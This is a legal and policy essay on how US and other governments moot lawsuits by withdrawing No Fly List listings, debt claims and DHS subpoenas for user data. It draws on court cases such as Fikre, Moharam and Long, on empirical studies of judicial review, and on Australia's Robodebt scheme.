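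Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, added that judges should not read the ruling as requiring the government to disclose classified information to prove mootness. Some district courts are poorly equipped to handle such information, and most court staff have no security clearance. Alito thought that unclassified evidence, or facts the government learned from the plaintiff during the lawsuit, might be enough. If lower courts follow this reading, an agency could defeat a case like Fikre's without revealing why it listed the person.

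*Fikre* makes the presumption of good faith hard to defend, at least as a lighter burden of proof. The Supreme Court said that the voluntary cessation test applies equally to governments and private defendants, which is the mildest of the three reforms Janssen had proposed. (The boldest would have applied voluntary cessation without exception whenever a government changes a law under constitutional challenge, and the other would have stopped the Supreme Court from dismissing a case as moot once it had agreed to hear it.) Moser, writing after the ruling, argues that circuit courts had been wrong to give governments an easier test. But the justices never mentioned the presumption by name, and the case did not involve a repealed statute. A judge could still follow *Fikre* and give weight to a legislature's vote as evidence that the old law will not return.

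Fikre's own victory was limited. More than ten years after he sued, the Supreme Court sent the case back, and no court had yet decided whether the FBI could lawfully use the list to recruit informants. To get that far, he also needed help from the large law firm Jenner & Block, the legal arm of a Muslim civil rights group, and a clinic at the University of Chicago's law school.

### What happened to 40 people who sued

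According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the hearing, the government's lawyer denied that anyone was manipulating the courts, in Fikre's case or in others. The lawyer argued that Fikre really wanted vindication for the past, which a court could give only through an advisory opinion.

The best evidence against this view is a count in the ACLU's brief. Its lawyers found at least 40 US citizens and permanent residents who had both gone through the government's post-2015 complaints process and sued over the No Fly List. The government took 28 of them (70%) off the list while their lawsuits were running. No court ruled on whether listing any of the 28 had been constitutional.

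Of the 12 who stayed on the list, only Julienne Busic, who took part in the 1976 hijacking of an American airliner, obtained a ruling on the listing itself. The D.C. Circuit upheld her listing in 2023. An agency following Galanter's advice would also have chosen to defend this case.

The timing of the removals also looks suspicious at first:

| When the government removed the person | People |
|---|---|
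| After a judge ordered it to disclose the person's status | 9 |
| Just before a deadline for written arguments | 3 |
| After both sides had argued a motion that could decide the case, before the ruling | 10 |
| After it had lost part of the case | 4 |

The brief gives no such timing for the other two. Adis Kovac was one of the four in the last row. After the government lost part of its motion to dismiss his case, it took him off the No Fly List instead of going on to the stage where it would have had to hand over evidence. A judge dismissed the No Fly List claims as moot.

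The other rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because motions can wait months for a decision and a removal made for unrelated reasons would often fall in that period. Seven of the nine people in the top row were plaintiffs in *Latif v. Holder*, a case that 13 people brought in Oregon. In 2014 the judge held that the complaints process was unconstitutional because travellers never learned whether they were on the list or why. The government had to write a new process, and when it applied that process to the seven, it told them they were off the list. Their case is a good example of a court changing how an agency treats everyone.

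The ACLU also had no comparison group. The Screening Center reviews its records on US citizens and residents twice a year, and presumably removes some people who never sue. The 70% figure strongly suggests that lawsuits prompt removals if few people are removed without suing, but it is unremarkable if the Center removes most people within a few years anyway. Only the government has the data to determine which is true.

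Few of these lawsuits get far. By 2024 people had brought more than forty suits over federal watchlists, and only one had reached trial. The plaintiff was Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian who had been a doctoral student at Stanford, and the case took eight years. In 2014 the judge found that an FBI agent had put Ibrahim on the No Fly List by filling in a form incorrectly. If the government had mooted the case earlier, Ibrahim would probably never have learned this.

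### The same assurance after Fikre

Fahmi Moharam, a citizen of the United States and Yemen, lives in America, while his mother, his wife and four of his five children live in Yemen. In October 2017 an airline refused to let him board a flight home from Saudi Arabia. He complained through the official process, and in 2020 the government told him that it had concerns about his "activities" in Yemen between 2011 and 2017. It would not say which activities, even to his lawyers who held top secret clearance. In June 2022 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued a final order keeping him on the No Fly List, and he asked the D.C. Circuit to review it.

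Six weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Fikre*, the government wrote to Moharam that he was off the list and that it would not return him to it based on the currently available information. It had given Fikre the same assurance, and all nine justices had found it inadequate. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless dismissed Moharam's case as moot in April 2025.

The main reason was the relief Moharam sought. His lawyers had expressly given up any request for a declaration or an injunction. They wanted the court to set aside the TSA's order and explain why it was unlawful, so that the agency could not use the same procedures if it listed him again. But the order had no legal effect once the government had removed him from the list. The court could only have explained the law without giving a judgment that changed anything, which would have been an advisory opinion. Fikre, by contrast, had asked for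 an order that could restrict the government in future, for example by forbidding it to count attendance at a mosque against him.

The court also defined the wrong that might recur narrowly. Moharam had complained that the evidence in his file did not justify listing him and that the agency had kept it from him, but he had not argued that any category of evidence was off limits. If the government listed him again, it would have to rely on a new file, and an objection to that file would be a different legal dispute. The judges therefore held that the problem was not capable of repetition. They thought even identical behaviour could count as new intelligence, because repeating it might make it more worrying.

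That last point is hard to reconcile with the spirit of *Fikre*. The justices kept Fikre's case alive because the government might list him again for doing the same things, whereas the D.C. Circuit reasoned that doing the same things again would create a new file and therefore a new case. Moharam, who will presumably keep visiting his children in Yemen, has much the same reason to worry as Fikre had. The two rulings are legally consistent, since only Fikre argued that the government's reasons were themselves illegal. The D.C. Circuit also wrote that it was not endorsing removals meant to moot a lawsuit, and that it expected the government to keep its word.

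Better drafting would probably have helped. Moharam could have argued that the government may not treat family visits or religious study in Yemen as grounds for suspicion, or that it may never keep its evidence from lawyers with security clearance. A challenge to a standing policy is easier to keep alive because the policy remains after any one file is closed. He could also have asked for a declaration and an injunction. It is unclear whether the appeals court could have granted them, because the statute that sends appeals against TSA orders to that court provides for affirming, amending, modifying or setting aside an order, and the judges left the question open.

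Moharam also had a separate lawsuit in a district court, which was on hold during the appeal. In it, he asked to be removed from the No Fly List and the wider terrorist database. He also asked for a declaration that the government would not put him back "based on currently available information", almost word for word the assurance he later got. The government's letter did not cover his other requests, including removal from the wider database.

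Saadiq Long's case shows the effect of a broader claim. Long served in the US Air Force for nearly 11 years, converted to Islam while stationed in Turkey, and later found himself on the No Fly List. According to the ACLU, the government told him this was partly because he had "participated in training" but did not say which training. He sued in 2015, and the government took him off the list in 2020 with the usual assurance. This is the case the Fourth Circuit held moot in 2022.

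In *Long v. Bondi* (August 2025), the Fourth Circuit held that *Fikre* required it to abandon its earlier ruling, because Long alleged that the government had listed him for his religion and other forbidden reasons, and the government's assurance did not rule out its doing so again. The government cited *Moharam*, but the court replied that Long had asked for a declaration and an injunction, attacked the reasons for his listing, and challenged the Screening Center's original decision to list him rather than the TSA's later order. An ordinary lawsuit against the office that makes the list is therefore harder to moot than an appeal at the end of the official complaints process. This is a problem for travellers because the government's letters direct them to the appeal.

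### How agencies can respond

After *Fikre*, agencies know fairly precisely what the declaration lacked, and the government will probably try fuller ones. A declaration that the Screening Center will not hold Fikre's worship or his refusal to become an informant against him would be a real concession, closer to Nike's promise, but it would protect only Fikre. If it fell just short, the government would learn from the next ruling what to add, while the plaintiff paid for another round of appeals.

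An agency can also take someone off one list and leave them on another. Long alleged that he was still on the wider terrorist watchlist, and in 2025 the TSA provisionally refused him two credentials he needed for his work as a truck driver. The Fourth Circuit held that this injury gave him standing to challenge the watchlist. He also blamed traffic stops on his watchlist status. Oklahoma City's police had already agreed not to stop anyone on that ground alone, so the trial judge saw no threat of another stop, and the Fourth Circuit agreed that the stops gave him no standing.

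Agencies may also learn to withdraw sooner, because the strict burden applies to a defendant who stops after someone sues. If the government removes a person from a list after they complain but before they file a lawsuit, that person has to establish standing and prove a risk of being listed again, with almost no access to the evidence.

The government enforces the No Fly List largely through Secure Flight's automated matching, so the reasoning in these rulings should apply to similar systems, even though none of the rulings depended on software. Suppose a police force deletes a person from its face recognition watchlist after they sue. The cameras are still running and the same officers still decide whom to add, so under *Fikre* it would not be enough for the force to promise not to add the person again based on what it now knows. A force that stopped using face recognition altogether would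 be closer to Laidlaw's closed plant, and a judge might want to know whether it had kept the cameras and the software licence, as Laidlaw had kept its permit. If the plaintiff complained only about one false match, the force could borrow from *Moharam* and argue that any later match would involve a new image and perhaps a new version of the software. That argument would be weaker against a plaintiff who challenged the force's legal power to scan crowds at all.

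The voluntary cessation doctrine also doesn't help plaintiffs who, like Doe, agree to drop the case. Some plaintiffs can keep a case open by claiming a token sum for past harm, though the federal government's immunity usually prevents that. The others have to keep arguing about whether the government might repeat its conduct, and Fikre and Long each spent about ten years in court before they won the right to continue. A plaintiff who can board a plane again may reasonably decide to drop the case.

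## The view that a withdrawal shows the law working

On this view, courts exist to settle disputes between particular people, and an agency that gives way has settled one, usually sooner and more cheaply than a judge would have. A traveller who can board a plane again, for example, has got what most people go to court for. The people who win this way often agree. Doe's lawyer called the Montco withdrawal a win, and the ACLU called its settlement for the journalists questioned at the border a landmark. Lawyers have reason to describe these outcomes as victories, because they have clients to satisfy and can claim their fees more easily if they have won, but a client who stays anonymous has still gained something real.

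It is harder to show that the public gains too. The missing ruling hardly matters if an agency that keeps backing down eventually stops doing what people sue it for, but the critics are right if it only learns to give way to the few people who sue.

### The government's case in Fikre

The government put the argument most fully in the Supreme Court. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Petitioners* (2023), Fikre flew from Portland to San Diego after the government took him off the No Fly List, and both sides told the district court that they no longer had a dispute about removing him. Fikre still wanted a declaration that listing him had been illegal, but the government's lawyers answered that a court cannot issue a declaration just to say who was right about the past.

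They relied partly on the case of Spencer, a prisoner who challenged the loss of his parole but left prison before the courts had finished hearing the case. The finding that he had committed a rape still damaged his reputation, but in 1998 the Supreme Court held the case moot because that damage alone was not enough for it to continue.

A 2009 case from Illinois is closer to the No Fly List case. People whose property the police had seized without a warrant complained that the state gave them no prompt hearing. By the time the Supreme Court considered the case, the property was no longer in dispute, partly because the state had returned some of it. The Court held the case moot even though Illinois had not changed its hearings. But it did not discuss voluntary cessation, so the decision supports the government less than it first seems to.

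The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2023) also argues that anyone who suspects strategic mooting must believe either that officials think Fikre is dangerous and have let him fly for nearly eight years to gain an advantage in a lawsuit, or that they think he is harmless and will list him again as soon as the case ends. Either would be serious misconduct, which courts usually presume officials do not commit.

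This leaves out the doubtful cases, which probably matter most. Officials need only a reasonable suspicion that someone is a terrorist and a judgment that he poses a threat of violence. They could honestly think the evidence against a traveller is just good enough to keep him on the list while nobody objects, but not good enough to defend in court. They would then lose little by taking him off, and could do so without lying or knowingly endangering anyone.

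The government denied doing this. An official at the Screening Center had sworn in another case that it never removes people "as a matter of litigation strategy or convenience". The government's lawyers said many of the plaintiffs had sued before the official complaints process was over, so their complaints, rather than the lawsuit, may have got them off the list.

The ACLU found that of 40 people who both complained and sued, the government removed 28 from the No Fly List, but this count had no comparison group. The Department of Justice's figures help supply one: in recent years, about half of the complaints from US citizens and permanent residents had led officials to remove the person from the list or downgrade them. If half of the 40 would have come off through the complaints process anyway, that accounts for 20 of the removals, and the lawsuits explain perhaps eight. Chance alone would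 produce a gap that large less than once in 100 times. So suing probably helps, but by much less than a removal rate of 70% suggests.

The comparison is rough and could be wrong in either direction. People who sue may have stronger cases than people who only complain, which would make lawsuits look more effective than they are. But the government's figure of half includes downgrades, and the government may have refused complaints from some of the 40 before changing its mind. For those people, the chance of coming off the list without a lawsuit was presumably well below half.

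The government also pointed to four cases in which plaintiffs had stayed on the list while they sued. One was Moharam's, and the government took him off the list about five months after the brief.

### What the government could and could not promise

At the Supreme Court hearing in January 2024, Justice Elena Kagan asked how often the government removes people from the No Fly List and then puts them back. The government's lawyer, Sopan Joshi, did not have the figure, but he knew of no plaintiff in several dozen lawsuits who had been removed and later relisted, according to the transcript. If that is right, withdrawals have so far lasted for the people who won them. This is good evidence against the fear that agencies wait for a case to end and then start again on the same person, though it does not cover people who never sued.

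Joshi had more trouble explaining what the government's assurance covered. Justice Sonia Sotomayor described a man whom the government had listed for holding a fundraiser for his mosque, and asked whether it could list him again for holding another one the next day. Joshi answered that officials never decide based on a single event. Kagan then asked for a yes or no answer on whether the same kinds of activity could put Fikre back on the list. Joshi said yes, because doing something again means more than doing it once.

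His colleagues had defended this in writing with the example of a woman who attends a terrorist training camp, renounces terrorism, and later returns to the camp. Most people would agree that her return is a new reason to worry. The reasoning is much less convincing for someone who returns to a mosque, and the government lost mainly because its assurance left that gap.

Joshi warned that if a plaintiff could avoid mootness by saying he did not know why he had been listed, no claim about the No Fly List could ever become moot. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought that might be right, since nobody outside the government has the information to judge whether a person will do the same thing again. Kagan and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested showing a judge the file in private. Joshi said the government had done so in cases that went to a ruling on whether a listing was lawful, but never to prove that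 a case was moot. He was reluctant to start because he thought revealing secrets even to a judge does some harm.

That reluctance considerably weakens the government's argument. The government may well have removed Fikre for a good reason, such as a source who turned out to be unreliable or a suspicion that nothing confirmed. A judge who saw the file could quickly check this. Without the file, a court has to trust the agency that made the original decision when it says the system corrected itself.

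The government's argument about staff time is stronger. Staff who assemble secret files for a court on people they no longer consider a threat cannot spend that time on other travellers' complaints. Someone whose complaint is still open would gain more from a faster review than from a judge's opinion about Fikre's past.

### Why agencies often stop only after someone sues

When an agency withdraws a decision after a lawsuit, the reason may be that nobody with legal training had looked at the decision until then. This explanation fits many cases, although the timing looks suspicious.

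In *The Dynamics of Judicial Review Litigation*, Bondy and Sunkin (2009) followed 1,449 claims for judicial review filed in England and Wales between April and December 2005, excluding immigration and asylum, and interviewed 123 solicitors from both sides. More than half of judicial review claims settled, and most of the settlements favoured the claimant. Many settled later than they should have. One of the most common reasons was that the public body's lawyers became involved late, sometimes only after the claim had reached the court.

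An official who withdraws a surveillance demand because a government lawyer has read the file and found a mistake is not escaping the law, and a judgment would add little. Some withdrawals probably happen this way. The Montco case fits this account less well, since government lawyers defended the summonses in writing and at a hearing before DHS withdrew them.

Bondy and Sunkin also recorded the objection that a settlement may serve the claimant while leaving the public without a ruling on whether officials broke the law. In England, once the court has given a claim permission to proceed, a judge has to approve its withdrawal. In practice this approval appears to be a formality, so it does little to protect people who are not parties to the case.

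Their study is the only one here that looks directly at claims that ended early. It examined how claims end and whether procedural reforms had made settlement more likely, but it did not track how a council treated the next person with the same problem. About 62% of the homelessness claims settled before a judge had considered permission. The rate could be that high whether councils were quick to correct mistakes or routinely refused people and gave in to those who found a solicitor.

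### Whether public bodies learn from being sued

*Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change* (Platt, Sunkin and Calvo, 2009) came closer to measuring this. It compared the number of judicial review claims filed from 2002 to 2005 against each of the 149 larger English local authorities with the authority's rating of zero to four stars from government inspectors. Because the study counted claims at filing, a claim that a council settled the following week counted as much as one that ended in a judgment, so the study cannot show which kind had more effect.

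The average council faced about five claims a year, though one faced 103 in 2002. Councils with more claims had lower ratings, after the researchers allowed for factors such as poverty, population and council type. This is roughly what one would expect if people sue councils that treat them badly. Supporters of judicial review like to cite the second result, that an increase in claims went with a better rating when the number of claims was held constant. The researchers cautiously took this to mean that a sudden rise in lawsuits pushes a council to improve.

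The figures do not really support that reading, at least if the increase is the change since the year before. In the model, each claim this year lowers a council's underlying score by 0.051, and each claim more than last year raises it by 0.032. Consider three councils that are otherwise alike:

| Claims last year | Claims this year | Effect on the underlying score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.25 |
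| 5 | 10 | −0.35 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.51 |

The council whose claims doubled has a worse predicted score than the one whose claims stayed at five, and a better score only than a council that had ten claims in both years. So the result may mean only that a council with a long record of lawsuits is worse than one whose lawsuits are recent. The researchers warned that something else could have caused both the extra claims and the better ratings. The study is decent evidence that lawsuits do not ruin public services, but weak evidence that they improve them.

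Their interviews are more useful here, because council officials explained why they changed. Many welcomed judgments, even against their own council, because a judgment told them what the law required. In 2003 a court held that the London borough of Hillingdon had to keep supporting young people who had come to Britain alone as child asylum seekers, until they were 21 or longer if they stayed in full-time education. Staff there said they now knew their responsibilities. A council that settles gets no ruling on what the law requires, and its staff may never hear about the case.

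Even a clear judgment had uneven effects. Many councils moved young asylum seekers into the legal category the court's reading required but gave them much the same service as before, since central government had not provided the money. One council lawyer said it would be foolish not to comply in most cases, because a local firm of solicitors would otherwise be on to them. Compliance there was partly due to the threat of another lawsuit, which supports the view that agencies can learn without a ruling. But the threat worked because the solicitors knew who the young people were and what they were entitled to.

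The evidence about judgments is more encouraging. For *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review*, Bondy, Platt and Sunkin (2015) collected all the judicial review cases they could find in England and Wales with a final hearing between July 2010 and February 2012. Claimants won 44% of these 502 cases. The researchers then asked the claimants' solicitors what happened afterwards and got answers in 198 cases.

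A court that finds a decision unlawful usually sends it back to the public body, which may lawfully reach the same result if it corrects the error. Ministers had argued that this makes judicial review an expensive way to reach the same result. Courts had invalidated a decision in 43 of the cases that claimants won. The public body had since decided again in 34 of those cases, and in 30 it decided in the claimant's favour.

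Of 103 claimants who lost in court, 41 still got a practical benefit, according to their solicitors. One council successfully defended cuts to its care budget but then dropped some of them, trained its managers and rewrote its guidance. American prisoners failed to get a court to stop British exports of a drug that US states could use in executions, but the government then stopped the exports itself.

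These last cases resemble withdrawals because public bodies changed course without an order, but the evidence has limits. Nearly all of it comes from the claimants' lawyers, since only 52 of 211 questionnaires came back from the other side. All 502 cases also went to a hearing. In earlier research, housing and homelessness cases made up about a quarter of the claims filed, but they make up only 2% of these judgments, so the claims that public bodies settle most readily are almost absent.

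The solicitors also reported wider effects, which depended heavily on the judgment. They thought the court had clarified the law in 59% of the cases their clients won and 27% of those they lost, and that policy had improved in 31% and 13% respectively. A solicitor specialising in prisons told the researchers that a judge had said prisons should disclose the minutes of certain meetings about high-security inmates. The solicitor had asked for them in every case since and never got them, but believed that things were changing in small steps.

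Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's 1990 study of American administrative law, *To the Chevron Station*, found that the person who sued got major changes in about 40% of the decisions that courts sent back to federal agencies. Robin Creyke and John McMillan found that in Australia about 60% of people whose cases the Federal Court sent back eventually got a favourable result. Bondy and colleagues cite both figures alongside their own, with a warning from the legal scholar Peter Cane that results from one country may not apply in another. Both studies cover cases in which a court ruled against the agency, so they do not measure what happens after a withdrawal. They also count outcomes for the person who sued, and those outcomes are not in dispute.

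Simon Halliday's *Judicial Review and Compliance with Administrative Law* (2004) gives less reason for optimism. Halliday studied how officers in three English councils decided whether homeless people qualified for housing. All three councils had faced a lot of judicial review, yet their officers kept making unlawful decisions. Some did not know the law well enough, and others cared more about managing scarce housing or catching people they thought were lying. Halliday did not separate claims that settled from those that reached judgment. But if officers kept breaking the law after so much litigation, a few withdrawals are unlikely to teach an agency much unless someone in it wants to learn.

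### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme of automated debt claims, is a hard case for the view that agencies learn from individual defeats. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, compared the earnings people had reported to it with those employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave yearly totals, so the department often divided the year's pay by 26 and treated the result as a person's earnings in every fortnight.

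A student might have earned $13,000 in the first half of the year and lived on benefits, without work, in the second half. That averages $500 a fortnight over the year, so the system would treat the student as having $6,500 of undeclared income while on benefits. Someone who could not find old payslips to disprove this received a debt notice. The royal commission that investigated the scheme, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that the law did not allow debts based on averages alone.

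When people contested their debts, officials often checked payslips or bank statements, recalculated, and reduced or cancelled the debt. Others went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace an official's decision with its own. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, decided that an average was not enough to prove a debt, and he reached the same conclusion in later cases.

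The department accepted these defeats for the people concerned and did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions made at that level, and they did not bind the department in anyone else's case. An appeal would have risked a published decision from the tribunal's upper level, and then perhaps a Federal Court ruling. The scheme ran for another 32 months. The royal commission later recommended that officials look out for tribunal decisions with wider legal importance and that the tribunal publish them.

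In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took the question to the Federal Court for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton. The department recalculated her debt and found that she owed nothing, which left her with little to sue about. The lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. The department recalculated her debt as $1.48 and paid her back. But Amato also claimed interest on the money, so the government could not end the case just by cancelling the debt.

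As a ruling approached, the government asked for advice from its Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that averages alone could not prove a debt. In November the government stopped relying on them and agreed to a court order declaring Amato's debt invalid. The judge who approved the settlement of a later class action put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people.

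Robodebt ended without a contested judgment, and supporters of withdrawals can fairly say that the prospect of one was enough to end it. But the government had already cancelled individual debts and lost in the tribunal without changing the scheme. It changed the scheme when it faced a plaintiff whose claim it could not easily end with a payment, represented by lawyers whose earlier case had ended in a withdrawal.

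### How far this carries over to surveillance

Everyone caught by Robodebt got a demand for money, so hundreds of thousands of people could compare their stories, find journalists and legal aid lawyers, and see whether the government continued the scheme. It still lasted more than four years. People under secret surveillance can do none of these things, and it is hard to see why an agency would learn faster when fewer people can catch it.

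The English research has the same limitation. Bondy and colleagues could count 30 better decisions out of 34 because the claimants knew whether they had received the care, licence or release from detention they wanted. Fikre knows that he can fly, but not why the government took him off the list or whether another agency is still using the information that put him there. If the Screening Center had corrected a bad rule after his lawsuit, neither he nor a researcher would be able to find out.

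Pressure from solicitors also works differently in surveillance cases. A council that unlawfully refuses to house people can expect the same local firm to keep bringing cases. No firm can do that over agencies' demands for data from Google or Meta unless the companies tell their users. If a face recognition search leads nowhere, the person searched for may never know it happened.

Some AI-enabled surveillance is more visible. Someone stopped in the street because a camera matched the wrong face knows about it at once, as does a passenger whom Secure Flight keeps off a plane. Those decisions resemble a refused benefit, and a police force that paid compensation for a wrongful stop might well check its matches more carefully. But it would probably learn only from the mistakes people can see. It could cut its false matches and still scan crowds without a proper legal basis, because people the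 cameras match to nobody have no mistake to complain about.

Officials' sense of duty might fill some of the gap. Platt and colleagues thought councils responded to lawsuits partly because their staff cared about obeying the law and treating people fairly, and there is no reason to think Screening Center staff care less. But officials who want to obey the law need someone to tell them what it is. The government's new complaints process for the No Fly List is the kind of learning this view predicts, but it came about only because of the judge's ruling in *Latif*.

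## Withdrawn demands for user data and what followed

DHS kept using customs summonses against online critics after it withdrew the Montco summonses on 16 January 2026. Nineteen days later it sent Google a new one under the same statute, section 1509, about a Canadian who criticises President Trump online. By mid-April it had sent at least four more, to Reddit, X, Google again and T-Mobile. In two cases a user went to court, DHS withdrew its demand, and federal prosecutors then sought the same user's identity through a grand jury.

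### Who issues a demand and who hears about it

DHS has used two subpoena statutes against its critics: section 1225(d) of title 8, an immigration enforcement statute, and section 1509, the customs statute from the Montco case. Under section 1509, the official issuing the summons must rank at least as high as a district director or special agent in charge, as the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) explains.

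Police usually need a judge's approval for a search because a warrant lets them take things at once, whereas a subpoena leaves time to object before a court enforces it. According to *Zero Evidence*, the legal journal Just Security's list of court decisions on the Trump administration's investigations, an agency seeking to enforce a subpoena must show that it has a legitimate purpose and that the records are relevant to it, a lower standard than the probable cause a warrant requires.

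This arrangement protects users only if someone objects. DHS asked Reddit to keep its summons secret, according to Civil Liberties Defense Center's *DHS Withdraws Summons in Resounding Win for First Amendment Rights* (2026). Reddit told the user anyway, but said it would comply unless it received a motion to quash. Google gave the Canadian 14 days to object. Instagram users in Long Beach, California, had ten days to find lawyers and file a case.

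Monitoring software could matter earlier, when an agency searches social media for posts worth investigating. In the two best-documented cases, though, DHS would not have needed it. One man emailed a DHS lawyer directly, and the Canadian often tagged senior officials in his posts, which can send them an automatic notification. ICE told Newsweek that it uses "various forms of technology" to investigate crimes (Robinson, 2026, *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*), but it named none. These cases are therefore good evidence of how DHS reacts to a challenge, but they provide little evidence about AI.

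### Fifteen entries on a list

*A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), has 15 entries on demands that DHS has sent to technology companies since early 2025. EFF records five as withdrawn after a court challenge. A sixth should be counted with them because the X user involved had also gone to court, in Texas, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026).

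| Outcome | Entries | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| DHS withdrew after the user went to court | 6 | Meta (3), Google, Reddit, X |
| DHS withdrew after the company questioned or opposed the demand | 2 | Reddit |
| DHS withdrew, no reason recorded | 2 | Facebook, Google |
| Company gave DHS the data | 3 | Google, PayPal/Venmo, T-Mobile |
| Company objected or user sued, no outcome recorded | 2 | Google |

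None of the entries includes a judge's ruling on whether the demand was lawful. DHS withdrew its demand in ten of the 15 entries, but this doesn't show that it withdraws two-thirds of all its demands. EFF warns that these subpoenas usually become public only when a user gets notice and sues, or when a company mentions them in a transparency report. A demand that someone fought is much more likely to be on the list than one a company quietly obeyed. Some quiet withdrawals must also be missing from the list.

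The withdrawal rate is easier to estimate for Reddit, apparently the only company to publish separate figures for DHS. It received 21 administrative subpoenas from DHS in the second half of 2025, and EFF records that DHS withdrew three of them after Reddit objected. That is one in seven, but Reddit says it routinely objects to overbroad requests, and the share across the industry could be far lower. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that DHS had sent hundreds of these subpoenas in recent months, and that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The entries cover about a dozen withdrawn demands. If DHS sent 300 in all, a figure chosen for illustration, it withdrew about 4% of them.

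Three demands that nobody contested in time ended in disclosure. T-Mobile gave DHS data on the Minnesota journalist Georgia Fort and others on the day DHS issued the summons. PayPal and Venmo handed over records about a racial justice organisation after 13 days. Google gave ICE the data of an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest. EFF has since cited a doctoral student's case in asking the attorneys general of California and New York to investigate Google for breaking its promise to notify users before handing over their data.

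DHS kept issuing section 1509 summonses after the Montco hearing, where its lawyer could not name any authority for its reading of the law. Five of the summonses on the list came after that hearing. But DHS began withdrawing its demands faster. It withdrew the Long Beach subpoena 67 days after the users sued and the Montco summonses after 92 days, then took three days in the next Google case and 15 in the Reddit case. An agency that expected to lose would behave like this, but four cases are too few to prove a policy, and the Google subpoena rested on the immigration statute.

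### The man who emailed a DHS lawyer

On 30 October 2025 a retired man in the Philadelphia area read a Washington Post article about an asylum seeker whom DHS was trying to deport to Afghanistan. He wrote to the publicly listed email address of the department's lead lawyer in the case, urging DHS to "apply principles of common sense and decency". About four hours later DHS sent Google a subpoena for private information about him and his account. In mid-November two DHS agents and a uniformed police officer came to his home and questioned him about the email.

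He went to court on 2 February 2026. The government's lawyer agreed to talk to his lawyers on the afternoon of 5 February. That morning, DHS emailed Google to retract the subpoena and said it had closed the case. In its notice ending the lawsuit, the ACLU reports that the government's lawyer did not explain why DHS had investigated him or give any assurance that DHS had not made, and would not make, other demands for his data.

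DHS left the subpoena in force for 98 days and withdrew it three days after the man sued. It may have finished its investigation, since its agents had already found and interviewed him and Google's records were probably of little further use. But in that case it could have withdrawn the subpoena in November.

His lawyers knew of four similar cases in the same court within a few months. They quoted Richard Salgado, formerly Google's director of law enforcement and information security, who calls the tactic "mooting and scooting". He used the phrase in February 2025, before the earliest demand on EFF's list, so the practice presumably predates the current cases.

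### A second demand for the same user

DHS issued its summons to Reddit on 19 February 2026. The user learned of it on 6 March, and lawyers from the Civil Liberties Defense Center, a non-profit, filed a motion to quash six days later. DHS withdrew the summons on 27 March without explanation. On 30 March the Center dismissed the case and announced an "unequivocal victory". On 31 March federal prosecutors in Washington, D.C., issued a grand jury subpoena to Reddit for the same user's data.

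The X user's case was similar. X told the user about a DHS summons in mid-March, and the user's lawyer, Joshua Koltun, asked a federal judge in Texas to block it. By early May, Koltun had learned that DHS had withdrawn the summons and that the Justice Department had sent X a grand jury subpoena. Bloomberg Government found that the same prosecutor had signed both grand jury subpoenas and that both told the companies to deliver the records to an ICE office, so DHS would have received the data even though it had withdrawn its own demands.

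A grand jury subpoena is much harder to fight. Prosecutors can issue one without a judge, and courts presume it is reasonable. Under a 1991 Supreme Court decision, someone who objects that the records are irrelevant must show there is "no reasonable possibility" that they would help the investigation. Bonnie Greenberg, a federal prosecutor for 37 years, told Bloomberg that only one person had tried to quash a grand jury subpoena in that time, and that the judge had refused. The court hears these disputes under seal, so other users may never see the arguments or the outcome. Both users moved to quash the new subpoenas before Chief Judge James Boasberg in Washington.

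A ruling that the customs statute did not authorize the summonses would not have prevented this, because prosecutors do not need that statute to use a grand jury. A ruling that the First Amendment protected the two users' anonymity might have helped them, because they could have cited it against the next demand. DHS avoided both rulings by withdrawing.

Prosecutors may also have had a legitimate reason to take up these two cases. Both seem to concern the ICE officer who shot Renee Good, a protester, in Minneapolis in January 2026. Koltun's client had posted an address, found elsewhere on social media, in what Koltun calls a sarcastic remark about donating to the officer. The Reddit user's lawyer suspects that the relevant post referred to where the officer had lived. Prosecutors could think such posts more dangerous than a Facebook page about ICE sightings, and they normally use a grand jury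 to investigate a possible crime. This would explain why no second demand is publicly known in the Montco case or the Philadelphia case, though grand jury secrecy could also explain it.

In Minnesota the government used the same tools after a judge had refused it search warrants. On 24 February 2026 a magistrate judge rejected warrants for information from YouTube and Apple about people charged over a protest at a St Paul church, according to Just Security. The defendants included Don Lemon, a former CNN presenter. On 3 April DHS sent Google a customs summons about ten YouTube accounts that had reported on the protest, including Lemon's. Google objected four days later. On 14 April the government sought information on the accounts of Lemon and Georgia Fort through a grand jury subpoena, which it dropped on 27 May, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Reporters’ YouTube accounts subpoenaed;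 orders later dropped*.

A judge found that prosecutors had not shown probable cause, and within six weeks DHS was using a demand that does not require it. The warrants and the later demands may not have covered the same data, but this sequence is still a reason to doubt that a judge's decision would have settled the other cases. Google's objection may have helped the journalists more than the judge's refusal did.

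### Attempts to get a ruling

After DHS withdrew its demands, the users in the Long Beach, Montco, Philadelphia and Reddit cases all either signed an agreed dismissal or dropped the case themselves. The three Long Beach users and the Philadelphia man kept the right to sue again over the same demand, a small concession by the government once it had withdrawn. The Philadelphia man's lawyers described a pattern of withdrawals in the same document that dismissed his case. A plaintiff would use that kind of evidence under the voluntary cessation rule.

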